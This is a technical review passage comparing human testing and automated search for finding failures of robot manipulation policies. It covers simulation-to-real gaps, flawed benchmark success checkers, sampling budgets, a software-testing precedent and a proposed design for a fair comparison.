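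The policy GR00T N1.6 opened the drawer only after knocking an object over, both in simulation and on the real arm. Peng and colleagues conclude that unsafe outcomes seen in simulation also occur on real hardware, but not at the same rate.

Differences in physics may not be the only reason the violation results differed between simulation and the real arm. The program that checks the rules needs the simulator's internal data, so an operator judged violations on the real arm, which means the method of judging changed along with the setting. The operator also judged success, and those results agreed well with simulation, but it's easier to see whether a drawer is open than whether an object briefly tipped over. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately.

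Sampling adds further noise. If a policy breaks a rule 20% of the time, 30 rollouts could easily give a measured rate anywhere from about 6% to 34%. If the true rates in the twelve conditions were similar, this noise alone could hide a real relationship.

### What the proposer, the place and the judge explain

These studies trace several of the expected differences between human testing and automated search to different choices.

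| Difference | Choice that best explains it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human testing produces descriptions of failures, while search often produces only a failure rate | judge | experts described failures in simulation; AutoEval gave a yes or no on real arms |
| Human testing covers unfamiliar kinds of conditions | proposer | mirrors and household dilemmas came from people and caused failures in simulation |
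| Human testing records drops and collisions that a success rate leaves out | judge | written rules caught many of them once people had specified what to look for |
| Simulated tests give misleading results about contact | place | generated objects broke down after contact; rule violations had different frequencies on the real arm |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the judge, because the expert labels and the AutoEval results support the same conclusion from opposite sides. Semantic confusion probably seems specific to human testing with real robots largely because the testers describe what they see. A search over object positions may cause the same confusion many times and record each case only as "failed".

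The evidence that a human proposer makes a difference is weaker. It shows that people came up with productive ideas, but not that a program couldn't have. A language model that proposes scenes might also suggest a mirror, and neither the mirror study nor the household scenarios compared people with such a model.

Whether a policy is tested in simulation or on a real robot matters most for the failures that automated search is supposed to be best at finding, which are narrow failures of geometry and force. These depend on exactly what happens at the point of contact, where simulators are least reliable. A search in simulation may therefore find some edge cases that don't exist on the real robot and miss others that do. Wrong-object failures depend less on contact, so simulation may be a better place to look for them, even though people usually associate them with tests on real robots.

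## Why direct comparisons are confounded and what a fair one needs

Replacing the tester, the place or the judge one at a time shows what each contributes, but not whether people and search programs would find different failures in the same policy. No published study appears to have given human testers and an automated search the same manipulation policy, permitted changes and budget, and then compared the kinds of failure each found.

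*Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025) puts people and software on the same team rather than comparing them. The team improves a robot's model of its surroundings, a list of possible states and actions, so that the robot can plan around hazards. A simple chatbot asks probing questions about the model, ChatGPT proposes additions, and one of the researchers narrows these to two to five at a time. After five rounds in each of eight settings, from a lunar habitat to a family home, a standard planner solved 350 of 400 planning problems. Real robots then responded safely to hazards in 10 of 12 trials. The researchers did not search for failures of a learned manipulation policy, and they kept human input on the questioning side to a minimum, so the results can't show what people would have found without the software.

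Two studies come closer to a direct comparison. Goel and colleagues compared hand-chosen with model-chosen handles, but the same optimizer did everything else in both cases. Watts and Cui tested human and machine wordings on one policy, but the machine got no feedback from the robot. Comparing human testing with automated search therefore means comparing studies that also differ in policy, search space, budget, place, judge, failure labels and reporting.

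### The policy and the search space

The shape search tested only policies that take no instructions, so unlike RoboArena, it couldn't have turned up semantic confusion, whoever did the testing.

Two policies with the same name can behave very differently. In *RoboChallenge*, which covers 30 tasks on and around a table, versions of π0.5 trained separately for each task succeeded in about 43% of trials. Versions trained on a mixture of tasks, with about 50 demonstrations of each, succeeded in about 18%. At putting four pieces of fruit into a basket, the first kind succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and the second in 0 of 10. Participants also run their policies on their own computers, so the organizers can't check that the policy controlling the robot is the one on the entry form.

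A program can find only the failures within its search space, and people testing at a real table have limits too. They can swap one mug for another, but they can't shift a mug by exactly 2 cm at a chosen moment.

### The budget

Let p be the share of the permitted conditions in which a failure occurs. The chance that n independent random trials include at least one such condition is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

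| Share of conditions with the failure | 50 trials | 500 trials | 5,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| none, because it lies outside the search space | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The number of trials alone can produce much of the pattern that people expect, in which human testers find obvious mistakes and automated search finds edge cases. If two testers both pick conditions at random, but one runs 50 trials and the other runs 5,000, the first will find the broad failures and miss nearly all the narrow ones, while the second will find both. It would look as though the testers had different strengths.

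The formula assumes that the policy always fails in those conditions. If it fails there only half the time, the effective p is half as large, and the chance of finding a failure in a 0.1% region drops to 2.5% with 50 trials and 91.8% with 5,000.

Neither people nor search programs pick conditions at random. A person who suspects that the policy has trouble with handles might use one trial in ten to test the kind of handle that causes the failure, and would then almost certainly find the failure within 50 trials. Whether human intuition beats a large number of automated trials depends on how often that intuition is right, which nobody has measured for manipulation policies.

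Equal numbers of trials wouldn't make a comparison fair either. The comparison of OpenVLA with its competitors took people about an hour for every 25 real rollouts, while the shape search could run 6,400 grasp attempts on variants of one object in at most four hours. Limiting both sides to 50 trials would remove the search's main advantage, and 6,400 real rollouts would take a person more than six working weeks. It would be better to give both sides the same budget, as long as it covers the time to build the simulator and to check what the search returns.

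More effort doesn't always make up for a difference in method. *Finding Errors in .NET with Feedback-Directed Random Testing* (Pacheco, Lahiri and Ball, 2008) describes a component of Microsoft's .NET software that 40 test engineers had tested over five years, by hand and with many automated techniques. A random-testing tool that learns from its earlier tests still found errors they had missed, about 100 times faster than a typical test engineer. But the tool started where the engineers stopped, so the result doesn't show which of their earlier finds it would have missed.

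### Which people do the testing

"Human testers" can mean very different people. *RoboChallenge* compared three groups on two tasks:

- Experienced testers had recorded the training demonstrations and tried to arrange the objects the same way.
- Uninformed testers had only read the task instructions and relied on common sense.
- Adaptive testers had developed the policies themselves and wanted a good result.

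The adaptive testers recorded higher success rates than the others. The uninformed testers got the least stable results, partly because they didn't know how far the objects' positions were supposed to vary. The experienced testers came closer to a fair result, though even they couldn't reproduce the same spread of positions each time.

A plot of one adaptive tester's trials shows how this happened. The tester had worked out where a box had to be for the robot to succeed and kept putting it there, although the placements still looked random. The researchers call this the "sweet-spot effect".

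The adaptive tester worked like a search program, but looked for successes instead of failures. An equally skilled tester who wanted the policy to fail would have put the box in the positions where it does. The first tester's records would then hide a failure that depends on position, while the second's would consist almost entirely of such failures.

With only two tasks, the comparison can't show how large such effects usually are. In the researchers' experience, success can swing from 0% to 100% or back with the same objects, task and policy. To address this, they lay a reference photograph over the live camera image so that the tester can move the objects until the two match. They found this more stable than relying on experienced testers. It also lets other researchers reproduce a scene in which a robot failed.

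### The place and the judge

Simulators reproduce success rates better than reasons for failure, so a failure class may be missing from one set of results because of where the tests ran. Less obvious conditions, such as lighting, also differ. A person who tests over several afternoons varies the light unintentionally, while a search in simulation varies it only if someone has put it in the search space. *RoboChallenge* leaves changes in lighting and slow camera drift uncontrolled, partly because the policies' planned movements hardly changed when the researchers altered an input image. But they altered images from a single typical moment, and other studies found large performance losses from colored light and shifted cameras.

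Like AutoEval, the online service Armnet scores policies automatically on a real robot. One of its tasks is to press two buttons that spring back, so the scene resets itself, which happens in few household tasks.

Automatic scoring brings errors of its own, and these can hide a failure class or create one that doesn't exist. Song and colleagues found their 61 checker defects with a pipeline of language models:

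1. One model reads the instruction and writes down what has to be true for the task to count as done. Separately, it reads the checker's code and writes down what the checker accepts.
2. It proposes up to four situations per task in which the two would disagree.
3. It writes a short program that creates each situation in the simulator, with the robot's own movements where possible, and runs the unmodified checker.
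4. A second model sees pictures of the result but not the code, and decides whether the robot did what the instruction asked.

Across 142 tasks, the first model proposed 568 situations. The checker behaved as predicted in 183 of them, and 61 remained after the second model reviewed them and duplicates were removed. Two human annotators agreed with all 61.

| Benchmark | Incomplete tasks accepted | Completed tasks rejected | Example |
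|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 | accepts a gripper that stops above a bell without touching it |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 | counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside the cup |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 | rejects the digit 8 after a half turn, although it looks the same |

Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and rescored the same rollouts. The verdict changed for up to 9.1% of a policy's rollouts. The largest change was for VPP on RoboDojo, where 13% of the recorded failures were actually successes.

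A success rule can hide a class of failures. In the bell task, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20% once the rule required the robot to touch the bell. Under the original rule, stopping short of the bell would rarely have been recorded as a failure, and an automated search would have had no signal leading to it.

The opposite happened when a robot had to put a stapler on a mat. The original checker rejected staplers that lay a few degrees off a required angle, although the instruction didn't include one. Evo-1 had no recorded successes on this task but succeeded in most episodes under the repaired checker. A search that varied the stapler's position would have found failures at certain angles, and these would look exactly like a narrow geometric edge case in the policy even though the checker caused them.

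Checker errors matter more when real failures are rare. Suppose a search runs 5,000 rollouts, the policy fails in 0.1% of them, and the checker wrongly rejects 1% of successes. The search then returns about 5 real failures and 50 false ones. A person who judged 50 trials per session with the same error rate would record about one false failure every two sessions. In practice, a person would probably make fewer of these errors because they could see that the task had succeeded.

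The repairs didn't change the order of the policies on any of the three benchmarks, so a checker can rank policies correctly and still give a misleading list of failures. Replacing the rule with a vision-language model isn't an easy fix, because on a benchmark that Song and colleagues cite, the best such judge scored 77%, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it recognized.

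### Labels and selective reporting

How many kinds of failure each method seems to find depends on how finely the analyst labels failures. If a search finds twelve mugs with slightly different handles and the robot drops them all, the analyst could count twelve edge cases or one weak grip. A human tester who sees the robot take the bowl, the plate and the cup instead of the mug could count three failures or one. Search will seem to find more kinds of failure if the labels are fine for geometry and coarse for meaning, and human testers will seem to find more if the choice is reversed.

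Stopping rules also affect the labels. *RoboChallenge* ends a rollout after more than four consecutive failed retries, so a robot that would have succeeded on its next attempt gets the same label as one that would never have recovered.

Studies also differ in which failures they publish. The shape search reports the worst shapes it found, while RoboArena's comments cover what an evaluator thought worth writing down. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed their household scenarios to bring out failures, so their failure rates partly measure how well they chose the scenarios. If those rates differed from one measured on a fixed list of ordinary tasks, the difference would reflect the tests more than the models.

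### A precedent from software testing

Software researchers have run the kind of comparison that robotics lacks. *Finding Faults* (Ciupa, Meyer and colleagues, 2008) compared three ways of finding faults in programs written in Eiffel: a random-testing tool called AutoTest, manual testing, and bug reports from users.

Eiffel programs contain contracts, which are conditions that must hold before or after a piece of code runs. When a condition doesn't hold, or the program raises another error, the tool records a failure. A contract can itself be wrong, so the researchers counted faults in both the contracts and the code being checked.

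In the comparison of AutoTest with manual testing, 13 computer science students had two hours to find as many faults as they could in three program modules. The researchers wrote two of the modules with deliberate faults and adapted the third from a widely used library. The students also had to demonstrate each fault by triggering a contract violation or another error, so nearly the same standard determined what counted as a fault for them and for AutoTest. AutoTest ran 30 three-minute sessions on each of the same modules, for a total of 4.5 hours of machine time, compared with 26 hours of student time.

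| Comparison | Found by people | Found by the tool | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and AutoTest, three modules | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| Users and AutoTest, modules with user reports | 25 | 268 | 4 |

The students and the tool found mostly the same faults, but pooling the students' results helped them a great deal. The average student found only about four faults, and six of the 14 were each found by just one student. Whether people outperform the tool in such a study therefore depends heavily on how many people take part.

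One fault that AutoTest missed was an infinite loop, which 9 of the 13 students found. The tool may have triggered the loop without counting it as a failure, because it marks tests that run out of time for a person to inspect. The difference could therefore come entirely from the judging rule. AutoEval creates the same risk for robots by excluding trials with motor stalls.

The user reports differed much more from the tool's results. In a broader run on 39 library modules, 62% of the tool's 165 faults were in contracts, whereas 64% of the 28 user-reported faults were in the working code. About 30% of the tool's faults involved missing objects or extremely large or small numbers, and users reported none of those. Much of this difference comes from the search space, because the tool's designers had added such extreme values to its inputs. The students, who were trying to break the code, also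 found faults of this kind.

For robots, this suggests that the tester's purpose may matter more than whether the tester is a person. RoboArena's evaluators try ordinary tasks to see which policy is better, so they are more like the software users than the students. A search program is designed to make the policy fail. Their findings might differ less if the evaluators were also trying to make it fail.

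The analogy has limits. The students tested only three modules, and none of them was a professional tester. One person categorized all the faults. The user figures include only the faults that users reported. Of the tool's 268 faults, 183 came from three modules that handle files and folders, and the researchers doubt whether those 183 count as faults.

A software fault is usually a mistake in a particular piece of code, so a programmer can check whether two failures have the same cause. Researchers can't trace a neural network's failures to a faulty line of code, so if a robot fails by taking the bowl in one trial and the plate in another, they have to decide by convention whether that is one weakness or two.

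### A fair comparison

A fair study would control each of these differences. It could work like this:

1. A neutral group freezes one policy, including its control settings, and runs it on its own computers. The policy should take instructions and succeed fairly often, so that both broad and narrow failures are possible.
2. The group writes down what testers may change: the objects and their shapes, the positions, the lighting, the wording, and disturbances during the task. Both sides get the same list and the same limits, and the group rules out tasks that no robot could do.
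3. Both sides get the same goal, to find as many different failures as possible, and the same amount of money for wages, robot time and computing.
4. Several people work separately, and the search runs several times from different random starting values. A purely random search with the same budget serves as a baseline.
5. Before any testing, the group fixes the failure labels, the rules for ending a rollout and the rule for when two failures count as the same class. A failure can carry more than one label.
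6. At least two judges label every recorded failure without knowing whether a person or a program proposed it. The study reports how often they agree.
7. The group replays each side's failures in the other's setting.

Atreya and colleagues already hide the names of the policies from evaluators, and a study can hide the source of a test in much the same way. But judges can easily tell from a video whether a rollout took place in simulation. If people use only real robots and the search uses only a simulator, the judges can guess whether a person or the search chose the test. A stronger study would add a group of people who set up scenes in the simulator and a search that chooses trials for the real robot. This would also separate the effect of the tester from the effect of testing in simulation or on a real robot.

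The replays help to explain why one side missed a failure.

| First found by | Result in the other setting | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Search, in simulation | also fails on the real robot | people missed a real failure |
| Search, in simulation | succeeds on the real robot | the simulator caused the failure |
| People, on the real robot | also fails in simulation | the search could have found it but didn't |
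| People, on the real robot | succeeds in simulation | the simulator leaves out something that matters |

One replay isn't enough, because policies behave differently from run to run. A failure that occurs 20% of the time has an 11% chance of not appearing in ten replays. Copying a scene exactly is also difficult. Atreya and colleagues mention layout, lighting and manufacturing differences between robots as obstacles. Hardware replays should therefore use the same arm as the original trials.

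Step 4 requires repeated runs because two runs of the same method can find different failures. In *On the Predictability of Random Tests for Object-Oriented Software*, Ciupa, Pretschner and colleagues tested 27 program modules with 30 random seeds each, for 1,215 hours in all. *On the number and nature of faults found by random testing*, a later article that analyzes more than 6 million failures, reports that the relative number of faults found over time was predictable, but different runs found different faults. If a search run shares only a third of its failure classes with the human testers, that overlap means little until we know how many classes the run shares with a second search run.

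The full design would be expensive. A smaller version could vary only the wording of instructions in simulation, where human testers and automated search can make exactly the same changes and no one has to reset the scene by hand. It would miss failures that depend on contact, but it could test whether people find semantic confusions that automated search doesn't.

### Estimating how many failure classes exist

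The overlap between the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many failure classes both sides missed. Suppose people find 12 classes, the search finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The search has then found 4 of the people's 12 classes, or a third. If it finds a third of all classes, its 10 classes imply a total of

N = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

The two lists together contain 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different classes, so 12 would remain undiscovered.

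This works only if a class that people find is neither more nor less likely than any other to turn up in the search. When the methods favor different classes, they share fewer, and the estimate comes out too high. Suppose there are really 20 classes, ten broad and ten narrow. People find 9 of the broad ones and 3 of the narrow ones, and the search finds 2 broad and 8 narrow. That again makes 12 and 10. If chance decides which ones coincide within each group, the number of shared classes will on average be

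9 × 2 / 10 + 3 × 8 / 10 = 4.2

and the formula then gives about 29. In this example, 18 or so of the 20 classes are already on the lists, yet the estimate suggests that around 11 are still missing.

The formula therefore fails when people and search are good at finding different kinds of failures, as is commonly expected. It can also err in the other direction. If both methods find the same easy failures and miss the same hard ones, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low.

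The estimates in the software study vary widely. The students and the tool found 16 faults between them, and the estimated total is 14 × 11 / 9, or about 17. For the users and the tool, the estimate is 25 × 268 / 4 = 1,675, which mostly reflects how differently they looked for faults. Small counts add more uncertainty. In the example with 12 and 10 classes, one more shared class lowers the estimate from 30 to 24, and one fewer raises it to 40.

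Estimating the total separately for broad and narrow classes would reduce the error. In the example with 20 classes, the expected overlaps would give an estimate of exactly 10 classes in each group. But researchers would have to define the groups beforehand and measure how narrow each failure is by testing the conditions around it.

### Would public failure records help?

A new project, RoboColosseum, may supply some of the data. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes the plans, based on a post by the project's partner Hugging Face. The project is to offer more than 100 robots, including SO-101 and Franka arms and Unitree humanoids, in 140 environments. The partners plan to run 10,000 hours of evaluation and publish every rollout, including the failures.

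Complete records would prevent much of the selective reporting. Anyone could count how often a failure occurs instead of relying on the examples a paper prints. Independent judges could label the same videos with one set of labels and see where they disagree. O'Shei expects the main benefit to be in training, because policies trained on recordings of slips and collisions could learn to recover.

*RoboChallenge* already releases all its recordings, and RoboColosseum would publish every rollout on a much larger scale. At 25 rollouts an hour, 10,000 hours would produce about 250,000 rollouts, or roughly 1,800 per environment. If ten policies shared them equally, each would get about 180 trials per environment. With 180 random trials, there would be only about a 16% chance of finding a failure that occurs in 0.1% of an environment's conditions. The records would therefore probably show common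 failures much better than edge cases.

They also wouldn't provide a comparison with automated search. For that, each record would need to include who or what chose the condition, what they were allowed to change, what they were trying to achieve and how much the trial cost. Someone would also have to build simulated copies of some of the environments and run an automated search in them on the same frozen policies. O'Shei mentions no such plans.
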